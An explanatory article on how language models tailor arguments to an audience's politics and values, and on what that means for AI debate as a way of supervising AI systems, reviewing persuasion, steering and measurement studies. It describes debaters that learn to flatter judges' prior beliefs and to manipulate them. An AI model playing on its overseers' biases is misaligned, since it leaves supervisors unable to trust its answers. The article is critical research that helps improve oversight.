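# Audience-tailored persuasion by language models and truth-seeking oversight by debate

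## What is audience-tailored persuasion, and why does it matter to AI debate?

Audience-tailored persuasion means fitting an argument to the people who will hear it. The speaker keeps the same conclusion but chooses reasons and wording based on what they know about the listeners, such as their politics or worries. Politicians and advertisers have long done this. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it on request for any audience a user can describe.

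AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. But the judge is also an audience, and usually has opinions. If a debater can win by fitting its case to those opinions, a method meant to find the truth might produce systems that tell judges what they are ready to believe.

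A courtroom trial is a familiar example of audience-tailored persuasion. Suppose a family says that solvent from a chemical plant has reached its well, and the plant denies it. Two advocates argue before a single juror who they know distrusts government. The plant's advocate dwells on the government agency that took the water samples, and hints that such agencies need to find violations to justify their budgets. The family's advocate barely mentions pollution law and argues mainly from property rights, saying that nobody may spoil a neighbour's land. Both advocates have tailored their cases to the juror's distrust of government, though only one is right about the solvent.

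### Writing for a named audience

A language model is a program that first learns, from a huge body of text, to predict which words come next. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions written in ordinary language. *ArgInstruct* (2025), a paper on training models to work with arguments, contrasts this with the older practice of training a model on inputs and outputs for a single task, such as finding the claims and premises in student essays. Instruction tuning uses highly diverse tasks, so that the model can take on a new one from a description.

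This is why one instruction is enough, and nobody has to collect arguments that conservatives like and train a special model on them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) got an advertisement for a particular personality by typing "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They expected this to work because the training text covers a wider range of human expression than any single author could read, and because human persuaders tend to write the argument that would persuade themselves, a habit they expected a model not to share.

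Before language models, software could already estimate a person's traits from Facebook Likes or card spending, as Matz and colleagues point out, but a human still had to write each version of a tailored message. Language models remove that step. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of research made public up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues add that a model can hold very many personalised conversations without a proportional rise in cost.

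Arguments can be tailored to quite different traits of the reader. Ideology, a reader's general political outlook, is the easiest to name but rather coarse. Moral values are more specific. Psychologists speak of moral foundations, the considerations people use to decide what is right: loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write appeals for climate action tailored to these foundations. The policy is the same in each appeal, but the reason given for it changes. The loyalty version is a call to stand up for one's community and country, while the fairness version focuses on the poor communities that suffer most.

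Tailoring to personality often works more through tone and emphasis. A message can be written to suit an outgoing or a reserved reader, or it can stress potential gains for one reader and risks for another. Demographic facts such as age, gender and education are easy to collect, but they are a weaker guide to why a person holds a particular view.

The most specific material is what readers write about themselves. In one set-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the model received each participant's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 and their written explanation of it. This seems to be a different kind of information from a label such as "conservative", which leaves a model to rely on what conservatives usually think. A written explanation shows which premise the reader's opinion rests on, or at least which premise the reader would offer to defend it.

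### Reasons a reader can inspect

Whether tailoring is objectionable depends on how the tailored argument persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a kind of manipulation.

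Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, offer a rough test by saying that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. They also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

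Tailoring can serve either purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues see "little inherent process harm" in it, meaning harm from the method of influence itself, regardless of the result. They count some tailoring as a duty of an honest persuader. Someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for rest that bear on burnout, and an argument in jargon the listener can't follow is hardly an appeal to reason. Knowing the listener also makes manipulation more effective, since fearmongering works better on a person known to be anxious. In the courtroom, the point about property is a reason the juror can examine. The hint about budgets mostly stirs up distrust she already had, and it gives her nothing to check unless the advocate can show something wrong with the samples.

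In practice the line is hard to draw. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Rational persuasion can also lead to a false conclusion, which may be the more serious difficulty for anyone supervising an AI system. An advocate may present only true facts and leave out the one that would have changed the juror's mind. The juror could then examine every reason, find each of them sound, and still reach the wrong conclusion about the well unless somebody brings up the missing fact.

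### The debate game

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward what they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training will teach the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda also lists raters' prior beliefs and biases among the sources of systematic error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but the model learns a bias that most raters share.

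Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge the work of a more capable system, typically by reducing a hard judgment to easier ones. Debate is the best known of them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which puts forward an alternative, still calls it the leading protocol. It comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who were then at the AI company OpenAI. In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

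1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A statement can support the debater's own answer or attack the opponent's.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

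"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It covers a tiny part of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters are strong, each will have steered toward the points that matter most, so the single line of argument they followed is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue.

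Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to give the same answer, which they consider an advantage because neither debater then has to fool the judge. Experimenters more often assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, so that they can measure how often the true answer wins. Once trained, a system can also answer a user's question without a debate, by giving the answer it would have opened with. Whatever it learned in training about winning over judges then affects that answer with no opponent present.

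Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks Alice. Training rewards Alice for increasing *p* and Bob for increasing 1 − *p*. Neither reward depends directly on the true answer, so the truth can affect the outcome only through what the debaters show the judge and how the judge interprets it.

Debate therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples suggests why this may be true. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a certain green patch is the cat's eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, says the patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green above or below the patch. Each lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each new lie gives the honest debater something else to refute.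 If this holds generally, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since any lie would let the opponent win. A result from complexity theory, proved for an idealised judge, gives this hope some support. They say that whether the claim holds for real judges and real questions is an empirical matter.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can question the consultant. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that the consultant defends it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one adviser knows more than the judge, may be arguing for a falsehood, and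 faces nobody with a reason to point that out. Consultancy remains a standard comparison, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it in the same terms.

### Where tailoring enters

Put tailoring and debate together and a worry follows in a few steps:

1. Training rewards debaters for the judge's verdict.
2. Verdicts depend partly on what the judge believed before the debate.
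3. Language models can fit arguments to such beliefs.
4. Training may therefore reward fit where its designers wanted it to reward truth.

Debate training is designed to reward models for winning the judge's verdict. Its inventors, Irving and colleagues, worried that judges might show belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs and not by its logic. OpenAI also acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied their paper, that human judges may "believe whatever they want to believe". Models already out-persuade expert humans in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), though this doesn't establish how much of their skill comes from tailoring.

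A debater can learn to flatter judges without intending to, because training reinforces whatever wins. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, warns that a system could learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language simply because judges find them more convincing that way. Such a system might have no notion of truth beyond which answers people approve of.

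A debater also may not have to guess the judge's beliefs. In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the judge begins by stating how probable each answer seems, along with any initial thoughts, where the debaters can read them. The judge has good reason to share these views, because the debaters then know which doubts to address. The persuasion researchers gave their model nearly the same information, an attitude score and an explanation in the reader's own words.

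Debate offers a serious answer to this problem, because the opponent can expose the tailoring. If the plant's advocate plays on the juror's distrust of government, the family's advocate can tell her so and ask what was wrong with the samples. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it, and Irving and Askell list pointing out the judge's biases as a legitimate move. A consultant has no opponent to do this. The opponent can also tailor its own arguments, as the family's advocate did with the argument from property. Since both debaters can be copies of one model, neither has to be better at flattery, and their efforts to please the judge might roughly cancel out.

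They might also fail to cancel, because the debater whose answer agrees with the juror's outlook can build on what she already accepts, while the other may need premises that she rejects. Irving and colleagues worried about the case where both debaters know those premises to be true. A debater can tell the juror that someone is playing on her prejudices, but she has to find that argument convincing too, and she may resent it. For this reason, Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could reach better answers than she would alone, while one who welcomes whatever confirms her view could reach worse ones. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they offer this only as an intuition.

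## How does a language model rewrite an argument for another ideology?

To play on a judge's outlook, a debater must be able to adapt an argument for someone with different politics. El Baff, Khatib and colleagues (2024) defined this as a task for language models in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, hoping to help arguments cross the divide between American liberals and conservatives. Human raters liked the rewrites, and a later survey cites the study as a success for ideological tailoring. But much of the improvement may simply come from the models turning badly written forum posts into clear prose.

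### From moral reframing to the Moral Debater

The idea comes from social psychology, where it is called moral reframing. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that people are more open to a policy from the other side when the argument for it rests on their own moral values. Stanford News (2015) reported that conservatives in their experiments found a defense of same-sex marriage significantly less persuasive when it appealed to fairness and equality than when it appealed to values conservatives hold more strongly. Matching the argument to the audience's values also helped when the researchers argued for national health insurance to conservatives and for high military spending to liberals. Willer remarked that reframing doesn't come naturally to people.

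*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with American adults. Moral messages persuaded people, but they also made people see the issue in more moral terms, which could leave them less willing to compromise.

Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) automated the technique in *The Moral Debater*, some months before ChatGPT came out, by extending Project Debater, an IBM system that builds arguments out of existing text. A user supplies a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations. The system searches 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic, and a classifier tags each with the morals it seems to express. The system then discards any sentence tagged with a moral outside the chosen set, keeps claims and evidence for the chosen side, groups them by theme and joins them. In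 the case against globalisation, the argument built on loyalty, authority and purity was that old traditions were giving way to individualistic, market-friendly ideas. The argument built on care and fairness was that indigenous people were being harmed while multinational corporations profited.

Three liberals and three conservatives then ranked such arguments on ten topics. Both groups preferred arguments based on care and fairness, though the theory predicts this only for liberals. On a scale where 1 is best, conservatives gave these arguments an average rank of 1.63, compared with 2.13 for arguments with no moral filter and 2.23 for arguments based on the supposedly conservative values of loyalty, authority and purity. When an argument went against their own view, conservatives ranked the loyalty, authority and purity version slightly better than the unfiltered one, at 2.19 compared with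 2.22.

Six raters are too few to settle much. The filter was also imperfect, since the unfiltered arguments contained a larger share of appeals to authority (54%) than the arguments meant to stress loyalty, authority and purity (47%). Two of the researchers had also scored the texts for argumentativeness beforehand, giving the care-and-fairness arguments 4.2 out of 5 and those aimed at conservative values 3.8. Conservatives may simply have preferred the better-made argument. El Baff co-authored this study, and her later one has the same ambiguity.

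### The task

A language model doesn't need to find a suitable sentence in a newspaper, because it can write one. El Baff and her later co-authors could therefore ask for something more precise. Call the original argument *a* and the rewrite *ã*. *E* measures how effective an argument is for readers of the target ideology, and *S* measures how close two texts are in meaning. The model has to produce a rewrite that satisfies both of these conditions:

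*E*(*ã*) > *E*(*a*)

*S*(*a*, *ã*) > *t*

Here *t* is a minimum similarity. Without the condition on *S*, a model could succeed by replacing the argument with a better one. El Baff and colleagues call the task effectiveness style transfer, after the older problem of changing a text's style, for instance from rude to polite, while keeping its content. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar task called "transsuasion", which improves the effect of a text but does not target a particular ideology.

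An invented example shows what the two conditions allow. Suppose someone posts on a forum, "u cant just let anybody buy a gun, its crazy, ppl die." A model told only to improve this might write, "Selling guns without background checks is reckless, because some buyers will go on to kill." For a conservative reader, it might write, "Responsible gun owners know what a weapon can do in the wrong hands. Checking buyers before a sale saves lives." Both rewrites keep the original reason, that people die when anyone can buy a gun. The model could also write that police officers risk their lives facing armed criminals, and that the country owes them checks on who buys a gun. This argument is much closer to moral reframing, but it gives a new reason, so a strict similarity condition would rule it out.

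The task therefore allows less tailoring than debate does, since a debater may pick any reason that supports the assigned answer. The example also shows that a rewrite can satisfy both conditions without tailoring, because the plain clean-up would probably be more persuasive than the original to almost anyone, conservative or liberal.

### Learning from votes that moved

El Baff and colleagues used debate.org to find out which arguments work on whom. On this website, users argued both sides of a question and other users voted. Users could state their politics in their profiles. An argument counts as effective for conservatives if a conservative voter switched to the side of a debater from the other ideology, and likewise for liberals. This measure is attractive because it is based on actual changes of side.

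Conservative voters switched in only 2.6% of the debates and liberal voters in 3.6%. The "ineffective" label therefore covers nearly everything on the site, from incoherent posts to good arguments that failed to persuade stubborn voters. A voter who switched had also read a whole debate, including the other side's arguments, but El Baff and colleagues had to treat each argument in it as a separate item because they had so few effective ones. The next section covers how well a vote switch measures persuasion in general.

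The researchers also looked for stylistic features that distinguished effective arguments. Readers of both ideologies responded to analytical language and to signs of inquiry, such as "examine". Effective arguments for conservatives contained more fear and sadness, more moral words such as "honor", more of the word "you", and more informal language such as "lol" and "okay". For liberals, words about family, home and wellness stood out. In total, 15 features were specific to conservatives and 14 to liberals. Some of these could well be noise, though they look plausible. The researchers computed around 500 features and counted a difference as significant at the 5% level, so about two dozen would qualify by chance.

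### Three ways to get a rewrite

El Baff and colleagues gave 500 ineffective arguments for each ideology to two models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's openly available Llama 2. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

The simplest method is a zero-shot prompt, which gives the model an instruction and the argument to rewrite. A one-shot prompt adds one example. More examples might have helped, but the arguments were long and Llama 2 could take in only a limited amount of text. For each method, the researchers tried five wordings: a base wording, three that each added a detail about content, style or the reader's ideology, and a "complete" wording that included all three additions.

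The remaining method, steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, found that the average activations for texts in one style differ from those for other styles in a way that can be put to use. For the argument task, the procedure is as follows:

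1. Run a sample of effective arguments through Llama 2 and record the activations at layers 18, 19 and 20.
2. Do the same for a sample of ineffective arguments.
3. At each layer, subtract the ineffective average from the effective average. The difference is the steering vector, *v*.
4. While the model writes its rewrite, replace each activation *h* at those layers with *h* + *λv*.

The number *λ* sets the vector's strength, and El Baff and colleagues used 0.2 and 0.5. The method is appealing because nobody has to describe what makes an argument effective for conservatives. The vector should capture anything the examples have in common.

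The vector also captures anything else the example texts have in common. When Konen and colleagues built a "positive" vector from restaurant reviews and asked a model steered with it about family life in 1980, the answer focused on a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. When *λ* was too large, a model steered toward sadness described a fictional character as "sadly sadly sadly". Steering hardly changed answers to factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

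People notice the effect of steering a model toward an emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people who read text from a steered Llama 3 model. Moderate steering made disgust and fear clearly stronger and kept the text readable, but it barely affected surprise. Anger or joy can be found in the words of a text, but whether an argument is effective depends on who reads it, and on debate.org it also depended on what the opponent wrote. It's not obvious that a model has a single direction in its activations for "persuades conservatives", and none of these studies tested whether one exists.

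### A classifier and five readers disagree

El Baff and colleagues produced around 30,000 rewrites, far too many to show to people. Instead, they trained a classifier for each ideology to predict from the text alone whether an argument would be effective, and compared its scores before and after rewriting. The classifiers weren't good, with a macro-F1 of 0.6, compared with 0.37 or 0.38 for random guessing. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally and has a maximum of 1.

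On this measure, the rewrites raised scores for liberals by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every model and method. Scores for conservatives stayed level or fell slightly. Depending on the set-up, the classifier judged 42% to 54% of the rewrites for liberals to be effective, and 14% to 26% of those for conservatives.

The 54% figure comes from a one-shot prompt with the style wording. The paper attributes it to Llama 2 in the text but to ChatGPT in the results table. The text is probably right, because the spread of scores and the similarity to the originals on that row match Llama 2's other results and are unlike ChatGPT's, and because the researchers later showed liberal raters Llama 2's output from this prompt.

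Three liberals and two conservatives then read 50 arguments per ideology, each next to two rewrites, and scored them from 1 to 5. The raters saw only material prepared for their own side.

| Readers | Text | Ideology in the prompt? | Effectiveness | Clarity | Faithful to original | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Original | – | 2.20 | 2.31 | – | 3% |
| Conservatives | Llama 2, steered, style wording | No | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.66 | 58% |
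| Conservatives | ChatGPT, zero-shot, ideology wording | Yes | 3.36 | 3.43 | 3.38 | 39% |
| Liberals | Original | – | 2.49 | 2.79 | – | 8% |
| Liberals | Llama 2, one-shot, style wording | No | 3.32 | 3.53 | 2.97 | 42% |
| Liberals | ChatGPT, zero-shot, complete wording | Yes | 3.51 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 50% |

The classifier had found no improvement for conservatives, but the two conservative raters' scores showed the largest improvement. They disagreed most with the classifier about steered Llama 2. The classifier scored that model's rewrites slightly below the originals, while the conservatives scored them a point and a half higher.

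El Baff and colleagues trust the human ratings and treat them as compensating for a poor classifier. They suggest that the liberal gains in the classifier's scores reflect the left-leaning tendencies of language models. That may be part of the explanation, but the classifier learned from posts on the forum debate.org, where the posts that were effective with conservatives used "lol" and "okay" more and addressed the reader as "you" more often. A chatbot that tidies up a post will tend to remove these features. The classifier could therefore have given the conservative rewrites lower scores because they didn't sound like forum posts, whatever their politics.

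The researchers also had GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, rate the texts while playing a liberal or a conservative. Both scored the rewrites higher. However, GPT-4 in its conservative role rated ChatGPT's rewrites above Llama 2's, by 3.78 to 3.52, while the real conservatives rated Llama 2's higher. The simulated raters agreed with one another more than the humans did, as expected of repeated runs of the same model.

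### Clearer or better aimed?

In the table, conservatives rated Llama 2's rewrites 1.49 points higher than the originals on effectiveness and 1.39 points higher on clarity. Liberals rated ChatGPT's rewrites 1.02 and 0.89 points higher. This doesn't prove that clearer writing made the arguments more effective, because raters who like a text may score it higher on every scale. But it is what one would expect if the models had mainly corrected the prose, and the originals, with clarity scores of 2.31 and 2.79, had plenty of room for improvement.

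The study had no comparison that could separate the two explanations. It could have shown conservatives three rewrites of the same argument: a generic clean-up, a version for conservatives and a version for liberals. If the conservative version did best, tailoring would be the natural explanation. El Baff and colleagues had all the material for this test, since their base wording produces something close to a generic message, but no rater saw that message.

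The raters were few and atypical. They were volunteers with university degrees, recruited through email and WhatsApp with an invitation stressing that they would be helping to reduce polarisation. A standard Pew Research Center quiz classified one of the two conservatives as a "stressed sideliner", a group near the political centre. The raters also knew which text was the original, because they had to judge whether the rewrites were faithful to it. They could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, since they had volunteered to improve public debate and were comparing a messy original with two polished versions.

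The raters scored how convincing a text seemed, but no one measured their views on the issue before and after reading. A conservative may rate a clear argument for gun control four out of five and still oppose gun control as much as before.

The choice of comparison also matters, because the originals had already failed to persuade anybody. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) gave models of the same generation, including GPT-3.5, a harder test. They had the models reply to posts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum in particular argumentative styles, and compared those replies with ones that people had written. Readers usually preferred the human replies.

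The rewrites may not have preserved the original arguments. El Baff and colleagues measured *S* by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Typical scores ran from 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. Such scores detect a shared topic well, but two texts on background checks can score as very similar even when they take opposite positions. The liberal raters gave Llama 2 only 2.97 out of 5 for faithfulness, even though its similarity score was 0.83. Models of that time did sometimes argue for the wrong side. Verma and colleagues found that in about a tenth of cases, Google's PaLM 2 supported the opinion it had been told to oppose.

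### Does naming the ideology help?

Two of the four sets of rewrites that people rated came from prompts that didn't mention ideology. Only the "ideology" and "complete" wordings mention the reader's politics, while the "style" wording covers only style. The rewrites from a prompt without the ideology did better among conservatives and worse among liberals. But the model and the method changed along with the wording, so neither result isolates the effect of naming the audience. Steering also complicates the comparison, because a vector built from arguments that worked on conservatives might add information about conservatives that the prompt leaves out.

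The base and complete wordings can be compared more closely using classifier scores within one model and method. With zero-shot ChatGPT, the complete wording raised the share of rewrites judged effective for conservatives from 17% to 26%. With one-shot Llama 2, the share rose from 20% to 23%. For liberals, the gains were 3 or 4 points. These results don't establish that chatbots write for liberals by default and need to be told when the audience is conservative, because the complete wording also adds instructions about content and style, and the average scores don't follow the same pattern. For conservatives, the average drop with one-shot Llama 2 was slightly larger with the complete wording than with the base.

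Naming an ideology had a clearer effect on whether Llama 2 answered. With zero-shot prompts for conservative readers, it declined 38% of requests that mentioned ideology and 13% of those that didn't. The figures for liberal readers were almost the same. It also declined more often when the original was toxic, so the rewrites it produced from the ideology prompts may come from a different and perhaps less toxic set of originals. This is another reason to be careful with small differences between wordings. With strong steering, Llama 2 refused less often, but it still declined 8% of requests that mentioned ideology for conservative readers and 13% for liberal readers.

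In their survey of persuasion by language models, Noels and colleagues report that the "ideologically-tuned rewrites were rated significantly more effective than the originals". The study does not establish whether ideological tuning contributed to the higher ratings. Finding out would require randomised tests against an equally good generic message.

### Changing the reasons

The closest later test with human readers suggests that style matters less than framing. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used a language model to try to make headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news outlet, more acceptable to conservatives. In the first experiment, the model only replaced emotive and moralised words with milder ones. Republican readers found the new headlines no more trustworthy or complete than the old ones, and were no more willing to consider the view in them. In the second, the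 model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and all three ratings rose among conservatives without alienating liberals. These ratings measure trust, so the experiments don't show that anyone moved closer to the liberal position.

This fits the suspicion about El Baff's raters. Professional headlines are already clear, so there was no bad prose to fix. Changing only the vocabulary achieved nothing, but changing how the text presented its subject helped. Moral reframing goes further by changing the reason given.

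More recent systems do give the model this freedom. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) has a model first describe the audience's beliefs and values. The model then divides the argument into subtopics and decides whether each should rely on logic, emotion or credibility. It looks for evidence only after that, and a final stage revises weak points. AI judges scored the results above those of competing systems, and the system shifted the stances of simulated audiences that initially resisted.

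Simulated audiences are an unreliable guide to real ones. Feroz and Kunst also ran their main experiments on simulated readers, using six OpenAI models up to GPT-5. All six produced a robust response to the change of vocabulary, which real conservatives had ignored. In the simulations, reframing also appeared to work best on people who identify strongly with their political side, a pattern absent from the human data. A model that tailors an argument using its own assumptions about conservatives, and then checks the result against the same assumptions, could be wrong at both stages without anybody noticing.

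The task has moved far from style transfer. In a prompt from November 2026, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gives a model one political proposition and one side to argue, and asks for three arguments from each of five ideological traditions. The ideology must determine the reasoning but never the conclusion, so the model must not change sides even if the combination looks politically odd. It must also find a genuine argument from each tradition without borrowing another's usual reasoning. A debater with an assigned answer and a judge of known politics faces nearly the same problem, except that the debater can choose whichever argument the judge is most likely to accept.

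## How is an argument's effectiveness measured?

Researchers measure an argument's effectiveness in several ways, from votes on debate websites to randomised experiments. The results often conflict, partly because researchers use "effectiveness" to mean different things. For example, El Baff's classifier and her conservative readers gave conflicting results for the same rewrites, and neither result could show whether anyone's opinion had changed.

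### Cogent, effective, reasonable

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, reviewed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and found three main ideas of what makes an argument good. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion and together give enough reason to draw it. It is effective if it persuades its target audience or strengthens the agreement of people who already agree. It is reasonable if it helps settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

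One of their examples is the argument against the death penalty that everyone, even a murderer, has a right to life, and that an execution violates that right. The reasoning is coherent, but someone upset by a recent murder may reject the premise about murderers and so not be persuaded. In the courtroom example, the plant advocate's hint about the agency's budget may be very effective with a juror who distrusts government. But it is barely cogent, because a motive to find pollution doesn't show that the samples were wrong. It also isn't reasonable, because it doesn't help the juror learn what is in the well.

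Three experts scored 304 short texts from debate websites on these qualities, from 1 to 3. Each expert's scores for cogency and effectiveness were strongly correlated, at 0.81 on average. Sound arguments may be more persuasive, or the experts, who were guessing at an audience's response, may have assumed that others would like the same reasoning they did. All three gave the same effectiveness score to only 42% of the texts, and one text calling for a ban on plastic water bottles got a 1, a 2 and a 3.

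### Votes and awards

An argument's effectiveness can be measured by the votes of real readers. El Baff's team counted voters who switched sides on debate.org. The site also let voters award points to each debater, and *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2022) used the point totals. There are far more points than switches, but the totals don't distinguish voters who were persuaded from those who gave most of their points to the side they already agreed with.

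On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to attack it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. A delta usefully identifies which reply worked. However, these posters asked for an argument, so what persuades them may not persuade someone who didn't, such as a juror. Studies that Wachsmuth and colleagues review found that the replier's reputation and repeated exchanges with the poster also helped, so a delta doesn't measure the effect of the text alone.

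Votes and awards also depend on who is reading. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, raised readers' prior beliefs as a rival explanation for results that other researchers had credited to the debaters' language. Kornilova and colleagues tried to separate the two with a model from educational testing, where a student's answer depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the question:

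*P*(argument *j* persuades reader *i*) = *σ*(*α*ᵢ*φ*ⱼ − *β*ⱼ)

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability. In a political setting, *α* can stand for the reader's ideology, with negative values for liberals and positive values for conservatives. *β* is how hard the argument is for anyone to accept, and *φ* is how much its appeal depends on ideology.

Suppose *α* is 1 for a conservative and −1 for a liberal, and *β* is 0. A generic argument with *φ* = 0 has a 50% chance of persuading either of them. An argument tailored to conservatives, with *φ* = 1, has a 73% chance of persuading the conservative and a 27% chance of persuading the liberal. In an audience split evenly between the two, each argument would persuade half the readers, so counting persuaded readers would not reveal the tailoring.

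Some readers are much more easily affected than others. Kornilova and colleagues applied a simpler version of the model to *New York Times* editorials that 24 reviewers had marked as challenging their views, reinforcing them or doing neither. They could predict whether an editorial would have any effect on a reviewer with 66% accuracy using only how often past editorials had affected that reviewer, and with 75% accuracy when they also used the text.

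### Ratings

Ratings are cheaper to collect. Readers score how convincing a text is, or pick the more convincing of two. Picking avoids differences in how generously people use a scale, but it only ranks the texts and doesn't show whether either is convincing. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that ratings may overestimate persuasion, because people give answers that seem desirable or respond to a hypothetical situation.

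A rating may also depend more on the rater's opinions than on the argument. Psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked Americans how true they found political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate arguments for those claims. Some arguments gave strong evidence, while others were circular or appealed to tradition or popularity. Agreement with the claim affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025).

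Their third experiment included self-contradictory arguments. For each topic, the researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning version from essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own political leaning, which is hard to explain by anything in the text.

But the three-to-one ratio isn't constant. In a replication with 112 Americans, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) found that good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones on a 6-point scale, while the gap between people who thought a claim extremely false and those who thought it extremely true was 1.2 points. Any such ratio depends on how bad the bad arguments are, and the belief gap here is between the two ends of the scale. As the researchers point out, the effect of belief isn't necessarily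 irrational. Someone with good reasons for a view should be slower to accept an argument against it.

A comparison of persuasiveness ratings for two texts with the same conclusion can still be valid, because the reader's existing opinion affects both ratings. But the ratings don't show that the opinion changed. After people read tailored messages, Matz and colleagues asked them how much they would pay or donate. According to Noels and colleagues, the effects on these amounts were smaller and less consistent than the effects on perceived persuasiveness.

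In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found that ratings and attitudes diverged. They had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt to them. Before participants knew this, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale. After the researchers told them, the gap shrank to 0.33 points.

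Attitudes moved an extra 0.57 points toward the adapting chatbot on average, with no clear difference before and after the announcement. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The announcement also always came halfway through, so boredom may explain some of the fall in ratings. Still, someone looking only at the ratings would have concluded that the announcement removed most of the chatbot's advantage.

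### Models in place of readers

Software can score far more texts than people can. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) found that models trained on the text of arguments could learn to score most of the taxonomy's qualities moderately well. They seemed to do worst on rhetorical quality, the group that includes effectiveness. The training data also had a length bias, so the models may partly have learned to recognise long texts.

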